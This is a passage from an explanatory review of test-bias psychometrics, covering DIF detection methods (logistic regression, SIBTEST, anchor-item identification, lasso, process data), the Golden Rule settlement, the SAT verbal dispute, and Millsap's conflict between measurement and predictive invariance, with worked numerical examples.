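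If b2 differs from zero but b3 does not, the question has *uniform* DIF, and the odds ratio between the groups is the same at every score. In the earlier example, b2 would be close to −0.46, or −ln α. If b3 differs from zero, the DIF is *non-uniform*, and the odds ratio changes with the score. For the question whose disadvantage switches from one group to the other, with the bands coded −1, 0 and 1, the log odds rise by about 0.89 per band in the reference group but only 0.42 in the focal group. So b3 is about −0.47, which is statistically significant with 600 test-takers.

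This matters for selection because a demanding college chooses from the top band, where the question puts the focal group at a 10-point disadvantage even though the average difference across bands is zero. However, in a large enough sample even a trivial b2 or b3 will be statistically significant. *Differential Item Functioning* (Wallin and Huang, 2026), a review of these methods, therefore recommends checking the size of the effects and how far the predicted probabilities differ, as well as significance.

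### SIBTEST and groups of questions

A mathematics test may have ten wordy problems, each slightly harder for people who learned English recently. Checking each question separately might miss all ten. Shealy and Stout (1991) designed a method for this situation in *A Procedure to Detect Item Bias Present Simultaneously in Several Items*. The method became known as SIBTEST after they published it in a journal in 1993.

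They began by explaining where bias comes from. A test is supposed to measure a *target ability*, such as mathematics, but answers may also depend on a *nuisance ability*, such as reading difficult prose. Bias occurs only when people with the same target ability differ by group in the nuisance ability and at least some questions depend on that nuisance ability.

The procedure then has four steps:

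1. Divide the test into a *valid subtest* of questions that measure only the target ability, and a *studied subtest* of questions under suspicion.
2. For people with each score k on the valid subtest, calculate the reference group's average score on the studied subtest (Ȳ_Rk) and the focal group's (Ȳ_Fk).
3. Average the differences, giving each score a weight p_k equal to the share of the focal group that obtained it: β = Σ p_k(Ȳ_Rk − Ȳ_Fk).
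4. Divide β by its standard error. A result well above zero indicates bias against the focal group.

For the single question in the Mantel–Haenszel example, β is 0.10, since the groups differ by 10 percentage points in every band.

The advantage appears when several questions are tested together. Suppose that each of the ten wordy problems lowers the focal group's success rate by 3 percentage points, that about half of all answers are correct, and that there are 300 people in each group. For one problem, β is 0.03, or about 0.7 standard errors, which is too small to notice. For all ten together, β is 0.3 marks. If answers to the different problems are otherwise unrelated, that is about 2.3 standard errors, which is hard to dismiss as chance.

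When the groups differ in average ability, step 2 needs a correction. Scores are partly luck, and among people with the same score, those from the higher-scoring group are more likely to have been unlucky, so their ability is slightly higher on average. Shealy and Stout adjust the averages for this. In simulations, the corrected method did about as well as Mantel–Haenszel in many cases where one question was biased, and it also did well when several were.

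The weak point is the first step, identifying a valid subtest. Shealy and Stout called this extremely difficult and left it to expert opinion or to data from outside the test. If the supposedly valid questions are wordy too, the procedure compares one set of wordy questions with another.

### The Golden Rule settlement

While psychometricians were refining matched comparisons, a lawsuit led to a rule that used no matching. In 1976 the Golden Rule Insurance Company sued ETS and the Illinois insurance director over the state's licensing exam for insurance agents. Several Black people who said the exam had harmed them joined the suit. A court dismissed the case, an appeals court revived it, and the parties settled in November 1984, before a trial.

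Toch (1984), in *Test Organization, Insurance Firm Settle Bias Suit*, reported the terms of the settlement between ETS and an insurance firm. ETS would put a question in a preferred class if at least 40 per cent of Black test-takers, of white test-takers and of all test-takers answered it correctly, and if the rates of correct answers for Black and white test-takers differed by less than 15 percentage points. It would build new exams from that class and use other questions only when there were not enough preferred ones. The agreement ran for seven years and required annual publication of results by race. ETS paid no damages and admitted no guilt.

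Martin Shapiro, the psychologist who helped Golden Rule design the agreement, argued that if two questions cover the same content and are equally difficult, there is no good reason to use the one with the larger racial gap. ETS's general counsel, Stanford von Mayrhauser, replied that inferring bias from a difference in performance was "an unwarranted inferential leap".

The invented students from groups A and B show the problem with raw gaps. Equally able students had equal chances on question 2, but the 20-point gap between the groups would keep it out of the preferred class. On a third question, 90 per cent of strong students in A answer correctly, compared with 80 per cent in B. Among weak students, the figures are 80 per cent in A and 70 per cent in B. Overall, 87 per cent of A and 73 per cent of B get it right, a gap of 14 points, so question 3 is in the preferred class even though students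 in B are less likely to answer correctly than equally able students in A. Its MH D-DIF is about −1.52, and with enough test-takers ETS would put it in category C.

A raw-gap rule can also make a test less accurate. Question 1 had a gap of only 4 points because nearly everyone answered it correctly. If the groups differ in ability, questions that separate strong from weak test-takers tend to have large gaps, so a test maker who avoids large gaps will discard many of the most informative questions. *Implications of the Golden Rule Settlement for Test Construction* (1987) applied the settlement's procedures to SAT items and concluded that the procedures were ineffective at detecting biased items and might undermine the test's reliability and validity.

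Shapiro, Slutsky and Watt (1989) defended the agreement in *Minimizing Unnecessary Racial Differences in Occupational Testing*. Michael Slutsky and Richard Watt were partners in the law firm that had represented Golden Rule. The three objected that the profession's statistics only find items that are out of line with the rest of a test, and that licensing exams almost never have a good measure of job performance to check the whole test against.

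They also described how ordinary quality control can make bias worse. Testing companies prefer items that correlate strongly with the total score. If a test has 80 fair items and 20 that favour one group, and the two groups do equally well on the fair ones, the 20 biased items will tend to have the highest correlations, because the total score also contains the bias. A company that reuses the items with the highest correlations will therefore produce a more biased test each time.

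This is a weakness of item selection that ignores groups, but a matched comparison of the same test could reveal it, since the 20 items would stand out from the other 80. Shapiro's original argument is stronger. Among truly interchangeable questions, choosing those with smaller gaps does not weaken the test, and it resembles the legal principle that an employer should adopt an equally effective alternative with less disparate impact. But the settlement did not check whether questions were interchangeable. Questions 1 and 2 could cover the same topic and both clear the 40 per cent threshold, even though a strong student is only 10 percentage points more likely than a weak one to answer question 1 correctly and 50 points more likely to answer question 2 correctly.

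The rule may have had little effect on the insurance exam. According to Toch, ETS estimated that the "overwhelming majority" of its questions already met the standard, and von Mayrhauser expected little change in either group's results. Reformers hoped, and ETS feared, that the rule would spread to admission tests. FairTest, which campaigns against the misuse of standardised tests, began in 1985, and its *Ten Years of Progress Toward Assessment Reform* credits the settlement with prompting the group's founding.

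### The dispute over SAT verbal questions

ETS was already checking its questions for DIF by comparing matched groups when Roy Freedle studied the SAT. In *Correcting the SAT's Ethnic and Social-Class Bias*, Freedle (2003) argued that the checks had missed a pattern across questions. Compared with white students who had the same score, Black students tended to do worse on easy verbal questions and better on hard ones. He suggested that easy questions use everyday words, whose meanings vary between communities, while hard ones use rarer words that people learn mostly at school.

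He measured this with the *standardization* method, which ETS researchers had developed. Like SIBTEST, it averages the differences between matched groups using weights from the focal group, but it lacks SIBTEST's correction for unequal ability. For the question in the Mantel–Haenszel example, it gives a difference of 10 percentage points.

Freedle's remedy was a revised score based only on the hard questions. He calculated that it would reduce the average gap between Black and white test-takers by a third and raise some minority students' verbal scores by 200 to 300 points, on a scale that runs from 200 to 800. *The Revised SAT Score and Its Potential Benefits* (Santelices and Wilson, 2015) describes the revised score as a way to compensate minority students for potential harm from the relation between question difficulty and DIF.

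ETS rejected both Freedle's evidence and his proposed solution. In *Examining Freedle's Claims About Bias and His Proposed Solution*, Dorans and Zeller (2004) ran their own DIF analyses, which were inconsistent with Freedle's analyses of old SAT editions. Neil Dorans also argued that the numbers in one of Freedle's central tables did not represent what Freedle said they did. Dorans found that when the table was constructed correctly, the effects were much smaller and did not justify a new score.

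In *Unfair Treatment?* (2010), Santelices and Wilson repeated Freedle's method on more recent SAT data and tried to answer some of the criticisms of it. Inside Higher Ed reported that they found the same pattern for Black students on the verbal test, but not for Latino students. They concluded that the SAT "favors one ethnic group over another". In *Unfair Treatment vs. Confirmation Bias?* (2010), Dorans replied that their article provided no evidence to confirm this claim.

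The replication makes it less likely that the pattern came from one faulty table, but the pattern is weaker evidence of an unfair total score than Freedle thought. Students matched on total score have about the same number of correct answers, so a group that does worse than another on the easy questions must do better on the hard ones. We can't tell from this pattern alone whether the easy questions understate Black students' verbal ability or the hard ones overstate it.

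Freedle's revised score is based only on hard multiple-choice questions, and students with low scores answer many of these by guessing. The revised score will therefore contain more luck, which pulls the averages of different groups together, so a smaller gap could mean that the score is fairer or just that it is less reliable. Cleary's and Temp's comparisons with college grades also offer Freedle little support, though the grades may have been unfair too.

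### Why a flagged question may be fair

Zieky insists that DIF is not the same as bias, and gives the example of a mathematics test with many algebra questions and only a few on geometry. People with equal total scores will be about equally good at algebra, but not necessarily at geometry. If one group has been taught less geometry, the geometry questions may show high DIF even though they measure geometry accurately. Removing them would improve the DIF statistics, but the mathematics test would then measure only algebra, a flaw called construct deficiency.

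Whether a question is fair also depends on the purpose of the test. Women taking a licensing exam for nurses may find a question about breast cancer easier than men with the same score do. Zieky considers the question fair if every nurse ought to know the answer, but possibly unfair in a test of general knowledge, even though its MH D-DIF value could be the same in both tests. Questions on military topics tend to be harder for women than for men with similar scores, so ETS tells its writers to avoid them in tests of general skills, but a test of American history still has to ask about wars.

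To call an item biased, then, a reviewer must show that the groups differ on it because of something it was not meant to measure. Wallin and Huang likewise treat a flag as a signal to inspect an item's content and purpose. At ETS, a test assembler who wants to use a category C question must document why the test needs it and justify why the difference is not unfair. An independent reviewer must also agree that the question is necessary.

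Sometimes too few people take part in the trial of the questions, so ETS can calculate DIF only after people have taken the test. Reviewers who did not work on the test and people from outside ETS then examine every category C question, in case the original developers are too lenient with their own work. If they judge that a question may be unfair, ETS leaves it out of the scoring before reporting results.

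## 1990–2026: The anchor problem and the search for causes of item bias

The methods in the previous section usually match people on their answers to the same test that is being checked for bias. Since about 1990, statisticians have worked out how much they can learn from the answers alone when they don't know in advance which questions are fair. Other researchers have looked for the causes of the differences, because a test writer can't tell from a flag for "gender" what to change.

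### A model that includes ability

Item response theory treats ability as an unknown quantity θ that researchers estimate from the pattern of answers. In the *two-parameter logistic model*, the log odds of a correct answer to question j are

ln[p ÷ (1 − p)] = a_j × θ + d_j

The intercept d_j reflects how easy the question is, and the slope a_j reflects how sharply it separates strong from weak test-takers. By convention, θ has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 in the reference group. If a question has a slope of 1 and an intercept of 0, a person of average ability has a 50 per cent chance of answering correctly, and a person one standard deviation above average has a 73 per cent chance.

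To allow for DIF, Wallin and Huang let both numbers differ in a focal group g:

ln[p ÷ (1 − p)] = (a_j + γ_jg) × θ + d_j + δ_jg

This model is the logistic regression from the previous section with θ in place of the matching score. If γ is zero and δ is −0.5, the DIF is uniform, and a focal-group member of average ability has a 38 per cent chance of answering correctly instead of 50 per cent. If γ is not zero, the DIF is non-uniform. When every slope is 1 in both groups, psychometricians call the model the *Rasch model*.

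The model also contains the focal group's mean ability, μ, so it has separate parameters for impact (μ) and item bias (the δs).

### Two explanations for the same answers

Unfortunately, the answers do not determine which of the two is at work. With uniform DIF, choose any number c and make two changes:

- raise the focal group's mean ability from μ to μ + c;
- change every δ_j to δ_j − a_j × c.

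The first change adds a_j × c to the log odds of each answer and the second subtracts the same amount, so no probability changes.

If all slopes are 1, the model predicts the same answers under two explanations of the half-standard-deviation gap between groups A and B at the engineering school. B's mean ability could be 0.5 lower and every question fair, or B could be equally able and the wording could lower its log odds of a correct answer by 0.5 on every question. Testing another million applicants would not show which is true. Chen, Li and colleagues (2021) write in *DIF Statistical Inference without Knowing Anchoring Items* that the two cannot be separated without further assumptions. If slopes may also differ between groups, the spread of ability becomes ambiguous in the same way.

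Researchers can still use the answers to compare questions with each other, because in the Rasch model c cancels out of the difference between any two δs. They can learn that question 2 is 0.6 easier for the focal group than question 1, after allowing for how hard each is in the reference group. But they can't tell whether question 2 favours the focal group or question 1 puts it at a disadvantage.

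### Choosing an anchor

The usual solution is to pick one or more *anchor items*, which the researcher assumes work alike in both groups, and to set their δ to zero. Wallin and Huang illustrate the danger with five Rasch items. The first three are fair, while the fourth and fifth are easier for the focal group by 0.6 and 0.8. An effect of 0.8 gives a focal-group member a 69 per cent chance where an equally able person in the reference group has 50 per cent. If the two groups are in fact equally able, the choice of anchor leads to these estimates:

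| Anchor | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 | Item 5 | Focal group's mean ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Item 1, 2 or 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Item 4 | −0.6 | −0.6 | −0.6 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Item 5 | −0.8 | −0.8 | −0.8 | −0.2 | 0 | 0.8 |

All three rows fit the answers equally well. A test maker who assumed item 5 was fair would discard three fair items, keep the most biased one, and conclude that the focal group was 0.8 standard deviations more able. The Mantel–Haenszel procedure has the same problem, because its matching score serves as the anchor. If the items were equally difficult, the procedure would make the three fair ones look about 0.35 harder for the focal group than they are.

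One way to choose between the rows is to prefer the one with the least total DIF. The absolute values add up to 1.4 in the first row, 2.0 in the second and 2.6 in the third. In the Rasch model, setting the median effect to zero always gives the smallest possible total. The median in the third row is −0.8, and subtracting it from every effect gives the first row, which contains the true effects.

This works because three of the five items are fair. If the true effects were (0, 0, 0.6, 0.6, 0.8), the median would be 0.6. The researcher would report (−0.6, −0.6, 0, 0, 0.2), so both fair items would look biased against the focal group. The rule can still work when most items are biased, if they favour different groups. The median of (−0.8, −0.6, 0, 0.6, 0.8) is zero, although only one of these items is fair.

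Chen, Li and colleagues proved how many fair items are enough for the rule to find the right zero point. If all slopes are equal, more than half the items is enough. If the steepest slope is twice the shallowest, more than two-thirds must be fair to guarantee the right zero point, though fewer are enough when the biases roughly balance.

If the wording lowers B's log odds by 0.5 on every question, the median effect is −0.5. Setting that median to zero removes the DIF from every question and lowers B's estimated mean ability by 0.5. The test then shows no DIF but understates B's mathematics ability by half a standard deviation. On this point, the algebra supports Shapiro and colleagues' objection to DIF statistics. To detect such a bias, the engineering school would need evidence from outside these answers. For example, it could give a random half of applicants the same problems in plainer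 language and check whether the gap between the groups is smaller among them.

### What each remedy assumes

Statisticians have developed several ways to proceed without known anchors. Each replaces the missing information with an assumption about the pattern of bias.

| Method | What researchers do | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Purification | Start with all items as anchors, drop any that show DIF, and repeat until the set stops changing | The first comparison points to the right items |
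| Partial invariance | Let some items differ between groups and keep the rest equal | The items kept equal really are fair |
| Alignment | Choose the group means and spreads that leave the simplest pattern of differences, often across many groups | The true pattern is also simple |
| Lasso penalty | Add a penalty for DIF to the model, so that small effects become exactly zero | Most items are fair |
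| Robust scaling | Estimate the shift between groups from all items, giving outliers little weight | Most items agree on the shift, and the biased ones are the outliers |

Purification can settle on the wrong answer even though it corrects itself. Suppose the true effects are again (0, 0, 0.6, 0.6, 0.8). With all five items as the first anchor, the zero point lies near their average of 0.4, so the effects look like (−0.4, −0.4, 0.2, 0.2, 0.4). A researcher who drops every item more than 0.3 from zero is left with items 3 and 4. Because these two have the same effect, the procedure stops, with two biased items as anchors and both fair items rejected.

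A short set of anchor items is less likely than a long one to include a biased item, but it links the two groups' scales less precisely.

The lasso, which Magis and colleagues introduced to DIF research in 2015, finds the anchors and estimates the DIF in one step. For uniform DIF, the researcher minimises

−log-likelihood + λ × Σ|δ_j|

The first term measures how badly the model fits the answers, and the second adds a penalty for each unit of DIF. A larger λ sets more DIF effects to zero. Researchers have not agreed on how to choose λ, and an effect set to zero may be real but too small to improve the fit by more than the penalty it adds. In the simulations in *Statistical inference for the penalized EM algorithm to test differential item functioning* (2023), one lasso method flagged fair items too often when many other items had DIF.

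The lasso also gives no valid p-values, and neither does purification, because researchers use the same answers to choose the anchors and to test the other items. Chen, Li and colleagues avoid this problem by explicitly assuming the least-total-DIF rule and deriving p-values and confidence intervals from it. They simulated tests of 25 items, of which 5, 10 or 14 had DIF, with samples of 500 and 1,000 people. When they aimed to keep false flags to at most 5 per cent of all flags, the average share stayed below that limit in every setting. The method also separated biased from fair items better than a standard test given five correct anchors.

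Most of the items were biased in the simulation with 14 biased items, but the method's assumption still held because eight favoured the focal group and six the reference group. The simulations show that the calculations work when bias is balanced or rare, but they do not show that real tests meet this condition.

The same researchers applied their method to a personality questionnaire answered by 823 women and 609 men in the United Kingdom. Of the 23 questions on extraversion, 11 showed DIF by gender. Men were more likely than equally extraverted women to report having a ready answer in conversation, and less likely to report having many friends. Those differences are plausible, but 11 of 23 is close to half, the point at which the guarantee no longer holds even when slopes are equal. A lasso analysis flagged seven questions, six of which were among the 11.

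Wallin and Huang recommend repeating an analysis under several plausible assumptions and reporting any disagreement. If the same question shows DIF under every reasonable choice of anchors, the case for reviewing it is fairly strong. But agreement among the analyses does not rule out a bias that all the questions share.

### Several characteristics at once

Comparing men with women, and then native speakers with non-native speakers, can miss a problem that affects a particular combination of groups. Suppose a question lowers the log odds of a correct answer by 0.2 for girls and by 0.3 for multilingual pupils. If these effects add up, multilingual girls lose 0.5. *Intersectional DIF* means that the combination has an additional effect of its own, so multilingual girls might lose 0.9 instead. A researcher who called the loss of 0.5 intersectional would be counting the two separate effects twice.

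*Moderated nonlinear factor analysis* puts several characteristics into one model. The mean and spread of ability can depend on age, gender and language, and so can each question's intercept and slope. It can treat age as a number instead of dividing people into "young" and "old". But the researcher has to specify which combinations of characteristics to examine, and some may contain very few people. A 2026 method by Ren and colleagues adjusts the estimates for small groups towards what the separate characteristics predict, with larger adjustments for smaller groups.

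*Rasch trees* search for the groups instead of requiring researchers to specify them. The procedure first fits one Rasch model to everybody, then tests whether the difficulty of the questions varies with any recorded characteristic. If it does, the procedure splits the sample where the change is greatest and repeats the search within each part. It might find that certain questions work differently for women over 40 with no university education, a group nobody had thought to check. Zeileis (2024), in *Examining Exams Using Rasch Models and Assessment of Measurement Invariance*, applied recent methods for detecting DIF in the Rasch model to a first-year mathematics exam, using possible grouping variables including gender, prior mathematics knowledge and experience. Debelak (2026), in *FairTree*, adapted the tree method to search for groups for which a machine-learning model performs poorly.

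All these methods still need a common scale, so the anchor problem remains for each group they compare. They also depend on which characteristics were recorded. Cohen and Bolt showed in 2005 that the people for whom questions work differently may overlap only weakly with the group named in a conventional analysis, so the group label may be a poor proxy for whatever affects the answers.

### Why "gender" is not the cause

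One SAT in the 1980s included a mathematics question about basketball that about 27 per cent more boys than girls answered correctly. Suk and Lyu (2026) argue in *Identifying Causes of Test Unfairness* that if a gap remained between boys and girls of equal ability, it would make little sense to call gender its cause. They follow the statistician Paul Holland's 1986 maxim, "no causation without manipulation". It is unclear what else about a girl's life would have been different if she had been a boy, so asking how she would then have answered is ambiguous. It is clearer to ask how she would have answered if she had known as much about basketball as boys typically did, and a researcher could try to find out by teaching her the rules.

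Some philosophers and computer scientists accept causal claims about things nobody can change, such as the moon's effect on the tides. The narrower view, which counts only things people can change as causes, is more useful to test writers because it leads them to something in the question they can alter.

Suk and Lyu therefore divide group membership into components. Their second example is a question from New York's 2019 Regents algebra exam that required students to know how many wheels bicycles and tricycles have. For students who were still learning English, two components matter:

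- *English vocabulary* affects whether they understand this question, but is irrelevant to algebra.
- *Understanding lessons taught in English* affects how much algebra they have learned, and so affects their answers through their ability.

The question has *separable DIF* if changing the vocabulary of students with the same algebra ability, while keeping their understanding of lessons fixed, would change their chance of answering correctly. A teacher could change students' vocabulary with a short lesson on the prefixes "bi-" and "tri-", and their understanding of lessons by teaching mathematics in their first language. The distinction matches the one between measurement bias and impact. Only the vocabulary component makes the question unfair, though the other may reveal an injustice in schooling.

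Estimating the effect without an experiment requires strong assumptions. Vocabulary can affect algebra ability only through its association with the other component and with measured background factors. Understanding lessons can affect the answer only through ability. The researcher must also have measured every background factor, such as family income, that could distort the comparison. The component must also correspond perfectly to group, so that all girls have little exposure to basketball and all boys have a lot.

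The last assumption is the hardest to accept, since some girls played basketball in the 1980s. Suk and Lyu defend it by treating gender as partly made up of such social experiences. But if exposure and gender coincide exactly in the data, researchers cannot separate the effect of exposure from that of any other difference between girls and boys that is unrelated to the ability being tested. The calculation reduces to an adjusted comparison of the two groups at equal ability. If girls were also less willing to guess, the effect of guessing would be attributed to basketball. The causal conclusion therefore depends on the researcher's prior argument that basketball is the only such difference that affects responses to the item.

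Suk and Lyu also tried the method on 2,200 American adults who took a 12-question mathematics test. Two questions expressed numbers in words, one giving taxi fares per quarter mile and the other book prices per dozen. They divided people by vocabulary test score, adjusted for income and college education, and used the other ten questions as anchors. Both questions showed separable DIF, with p-values of 0.003 and 0.012.

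This example is more convincing than the basketball one because the researchers measured the component itself. But the Mantel–Haenszel procedure and logistic regression had flagged the same two questions, so the new method mainly added the adjustment for background and a more specific explanation. If the ten anchor questions also depended on vocabulary, the estimates would show only how much more these two questions depended on it. Rewriting "a dozen" as "12" for a random half of test-takers would be a more direct check.

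The method can also need a large sample. In simulations with an effect of 0.5 in log odds and groups of different ability, it found the DIF in 13 per cent of samples of 1,000 people and 78 per cent of samples of 4,000.

### Evidence from clicks and keystrokes

A computer can record each click and keystroke a person makes during a test. These records, which psychometricians call *process data*, may reveal difficulties unrelated to what the test is meant to measure that are not visible in the final answers.

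Chen, Zhang and Liu (2025), in *Reducing Differential Item Functioning via Process Data*, studied 8,398 adults from 17 countries who completed 13 tasks in an international survey of problem solving with digital technology. They compared people on either side of age 47 and found DIF on 12 of the tasks. One task asked people to sort replies to a party invitation into email folders, and older people did worse than younger people with the same estimated ability. Of those who dragged and dropped emails, 74.4 per cent got the task right, compared with 26.3 per cent of those who did not. Chen, Zhang and Liu suggest that older people may have been less used to dragging with a mouse, or that the small print and narrow gaps between folders caused mistakes.

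Their correction has three steps:

1. Convert each person's sequence of actions into 100 numbers, so that people who acted similarly get similar numbers.
2. Find a weighted sum of these numbers, η, that makes age as uninformative as possible. Once ability and η are in the equation for the answer, adding the age group should hardly improve the fit.
3. Estimate each person's ability again, with η included in the equation for every task that showed DIF.

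The final score depends on a person's answers and actions but not directly on age, although the researchers use age to choose the weights. In *Analyzing Process Data from Computer-Based Assessments*, Hwangbo, Park and colleagues (2026) also describe an earlier method by Qi that adds one behavioural feature at a time until the difference between the groups is no longer significant. They warn that such stepwise selection can be unstable.

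Removing DIF this way can also stop an item from measuring ability. The action records predict perfectly whether a person completed each task correctly, so putting all 100 numbers into the equation would eliminate the DIF but leave almost nothing for ability to explain. Even with the single sum η, the logistic version of the model lost much of its *information*, a measure of how precisely an answer measures ability. On the email task it fell from 0.83 to 0.20 after the correction for age, and on a task about buying a book it fell from 0.51 to 0.007, so the corrected book task barely measures problem-solving ability.

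Chen, Zhang and Liu also faced the anchor problem. They had no tasks known to be fair, so they first estimated ability as if all 13 were. In the logistic results, seven tasks then looked easier for older people and six looked harder. Starting from that assumption tends to produce effects that roughly cancel, even when the true effects don't. If unfamiliar software had held older people back on every task, most of that loss would have appeared as lower ability.

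The gap between 74.4 and 26.3 per cent also does not establish that dragging caused the failures, because people who did not understand the instructions may never have started moving emails. Wallin and Huang caution that a group difference can shrink after adjustment for a recorded behaviour even if that behaviour did not cause the difference. A short response time, for instance, may come from fluency, guessing or loss of interest.

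Whether the correction is fair also depends on what the survey is for. Its definition of problem solving includes using digital technology to carry out practical tasks, and moving an email is arguably one of them. An employer interested in how well people cope with office software might want that skill in the score, while a researcher studying reasoning would not. If the survey's designers decided that skill at dragging was irrelevant, they could add a button that moves an email without dragging and compare the age groups again.

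## 1997–2016: Why an equally accurate measure can fail Cleary's test

A test with no biased questions gives equally able people the same expected score, whichever group they belong to. If the groups differ in average ability, comparing their regression lines will usually still show bias by Cleary's definition, in favour of the lower-scoring group, because no test is perfectly reliable. The psychometrician Roger Millsap proved a general version of this result in 1997, three decades after Cleary found that the SAT overpredicted Black students' grades at one college. Researchers still disagree about how much of the overprediction in real data comes from this effect.

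### How random error separates the lines

Let X be a person's test score, Y the criterion and θ the person's true level of the construct:

X = θ + e

Y = β × θ + u

Here e is random error in the score, and u is everything else that affects the criterion, such as motivation or luck. Both average zero in each group and are unrelated to θ and to each other. People with the same θ therefore have the same expected score regardless of group, so the test has no measurement bias. Each unit of θ adds β to the criterion in both groups. The groups differ only in their mean θ, μ_A and μ_B.

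The reliability ρ is the variance of θ divided by the variance of X, and it is the same in both groups. Each group's regression line follows in three steps:

1. The slope is the covariance of X and Y divided by the variance of X. Because the errors are unrelated to everything else, the covariance is β times the variance of θ, and the slope is βρ.
2. The line passes through the group's average score, μ_g, and its average criterion, βμ_g. The intercept is therefore βμ_g − βρμ_g, or β(1 − ρ)μ_g.
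3. The two lines are parallel, and B's is lower by β(1 − ρ)(μ_A − μ_B).

Suppose that θ and the criterion each have a standard deviation of 1 within the groups, β is 0.5, the reliability is 0.8 and A's mean is 1 higher than B's. Both groups' lines have a slope of 0.4, and B's line is 0.5 × 0.2 × 1 = 0.1 below A's. A college that used A's line for everyone would overpredict B's criterion scores by 0.1 standard deviations at every test score. With equally large groups, a common line would overpredict B's criterion scores by about 0.04 on average and underpredict A's by the same amount.

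The reason is the one that led Shealy and Stout to correct their matched comparisons: among people with the same score, those from the higher-scoring group are more likely to have been unlucky. In 1927 Truman Kelley published a formula for the best estimate of a person's true level from the score and the group's average:

estimated θ = ρX + (1 − ρ)μ_g

Suppose one applicant from each group scores halfway between the group means. If the means are 0.5 for A and −0.5 for B, both applicants score 0, and the estimates are 0.1 for the applicant from A and −0.1 for the applicant from B. Multiplying the difference of 0.2 by β gives the same 0.1 as before.

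The lines coincide if the groups have equal means, if the test is perfectly reliable, or if the construct has no effect on the criterion. They can also be so close that the difference hardly matters. At the engineering school, with a reliability of 0.90 and a gap of 40 points, B's line would be about 0.013 grade points below A's.

Otherwise, as Millsap pointed out in 2007, the test maker could bring the lines together by adding questions biased against the lower-scoring group. In the example, questions that unfairly lowered the score of every member of B by 0.25 would move B's line left by 0.25. With a slope of 0.4, that raises the line by 0.1. The test would then pass Cleary's check while understating the ability of everyone in B.

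### Millsap's result

Millsap worked with the common factor model, in which a single construct accounts for what the measures have in common. In *Measurement Invariance Versus Selection Invariance*, Borsboom, Romeijn and Wicherts (2008) summarize his conclusion that, apart from "some esoteric situations", a test cannot have both measurement invariance and equal prediction when the groups differ on the construct.

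The conflict also affects slopes. Suppose the test's random error has a variance of 0.25 in both groups, but the variance of θ is 1 in A and 0.64 in B. The reliability is then 0.80 in A and 0.72 in B, and if β is 0.5, the slopes are 0.40 and 0.36. A researcher might conclude that the test works less well for B, although it measures people in both groups equally precisely.

Real groups may also differ in ways that the model leaves out. If B's students worked harder and earned grades 0.1 higher than their ability alone would predict, the two effects would cancel and the lines would coincide. Equal regression lines therefore do not prove that a test is either biased or fair.

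Many psychologists had nevertheless treated equal regression lines as evidence of unbiased measurement. Borsboom (2006) used their neglect of Millsap's result as an example of how little psychologists applied psychometric theory. Borsboom and colleagues later traced the confusion to two assumptions, that the criterion is the same thing as the construct and that if scores predict the criterion equally well in both groups, the criterion must also predict scores equally well. The example shows that the second assumption is false. The test has no measurement bias, but among people with the same criterion performance, members of B score 0.75 lower than members of A on average. Someone who predicted scores from performance would therefore conclude that the test was heavily biased against B, even though predicting performance from scores would suggest that it slightly favoured B.

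Borsboom and colleagues concluded that psychologists should define test bias by measurement invariance. They also objected that a predictive definition depends on which outcome researchers choose and when they measure it. Whether a test counts as biased could depend on whether the outcome is first-year grades or graduation.

That is a good argument about what "bias" should mean, but comparing regression lines is still useful. A college that bases admission on predicted grades needs to know whether its predictions are too high for some students, although it cannot learn from this comparison whether the test's questions are fair. Researchers could check both properties with the same data, but Millsap wrote in 2007 that they very rarely did.

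### One cut-off, unequal errors

Borsboom and colleagues found a similar conflict in decisions to accept or reject people. They called a test *selection invariant* if four rates are equal across groups: the share of capable applicants who are accepted (Cole's condition), the share of accepted applicants who are capable (Linn's), the share of incapable applicants who are rejected, and the share of rejected applicants who are incapable. In their analysis, an applicant is capable if θ is above some threshold, so unfair grades or ratings do not affect who counts as capable.

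A test with measurement invariance gives equally able people from different groups the same chance of passing, but it can still fail to meet these conditions because capable applicants are not all equally able. In a simplified example from the paper, the test wrongly rejects 16 per cent of applicants modestly above the threshold and 2 per cent of those far above it, regardless of group. Of the capable applicants in the higher-scoring group, 20 per cent are modestly above the threshold and 80 per cent are far above it. In the lower-scoring group, the proportions are reversed. The test therefore rejects about 5 per cent of capable applicants in the higher-scoring group and 13 per cent in the lower-scoring one.

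The general proof assumes that ability is normally distributed with the same spread in both groups, that scores rise in a straight line with ability, that errors are normal and equally large at every level of ability, and that everyone faces the same cut-off. In the group with higher average ability, the test then accepts a larger share of the capable people, and a larger share of those it accepts are capable. It is better at rejecting incapable people in the other group. Borsboom and colleagues argued that if the spreads differ, at least two of the four rates must still be unequal. *Measurement Invariance, Selection Invariance, and Fair Selection Revisited* (Heesen and Romeijn, 2022) corrected and generalised these results.

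Borsboom and colleagues simulated two groups of equal size whose average abilities were one standard deviation apart, and selected the top 5 or 25 per cent of all applicants. The share of capable applicants who were accepted differed between the groups by 5 to 10 percentage points. The share of accepted applicants who were capable differed by up to 20 points when the tests were less reliable.

A college could use Kelley's formula to make better guesses about applicants, but it would have to mark down members of the lower-scoring group because of their group's average. The statistician Howard Wainer, whom Borsboom and colleagues quote, considers this acceptable when a doctor is diagnosing a patient, but not when people are competing for a place. American employers who did this would violate the 1991 ban on adjusting scores by race or sex.

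Borsboom and colleagues proposed asking extra questions of everyone who scores close to the cut-off, where most wrong decisions occur. This would reduce, but not eliminate, the difference in error rates without treating the groups differently. They did not specify how many questions a test would need.

### The established finding and a challenge to it

By 2010, overprediction was one of the best-established findings in research on test bias. *Revival of Test Bias Research in Preemployment Testing* (Aguinis, Culpepper and Pierce, 2010) lists studies that found it for Black and Hispanic applicants in the United States and for other ethnic minorities in the Netherlands, Israel and South Africa. The Society for Industrial and Organizational Psychology reported in its 2003 principles for personnel selection that slopes rarely differed between groups, and that when intercepts differed, the common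 line typically overpredicted minority performance.

Aguinis and colleagues argued that researchers would probably have reached this conclusion even if it were wrong, because the usual regression test exaggerates differences in intercepts and misses differences in slopes. They supported this with algebra and with simulations of nearly 16 billion samples, covering about 3.2 million combinations of sample size, reliability, group gap and other conditions.

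#### Intercepts

For intercepts, one of Aguinis and colleagues' cases uses the same values as the derivation above: a reliability of 0.8, a gap of 1 and a correlation of 0.5 between error-free scores and the criterion. A fifth of the people belong to the minority. At the usual 5 per cent significance level, a researcher should find an intercept difference by chance in 5 per cent of samples. They calculated that the researcher would find one in about 12 per cent of samples of 250 people and 46 per cent of samples of 1,500.

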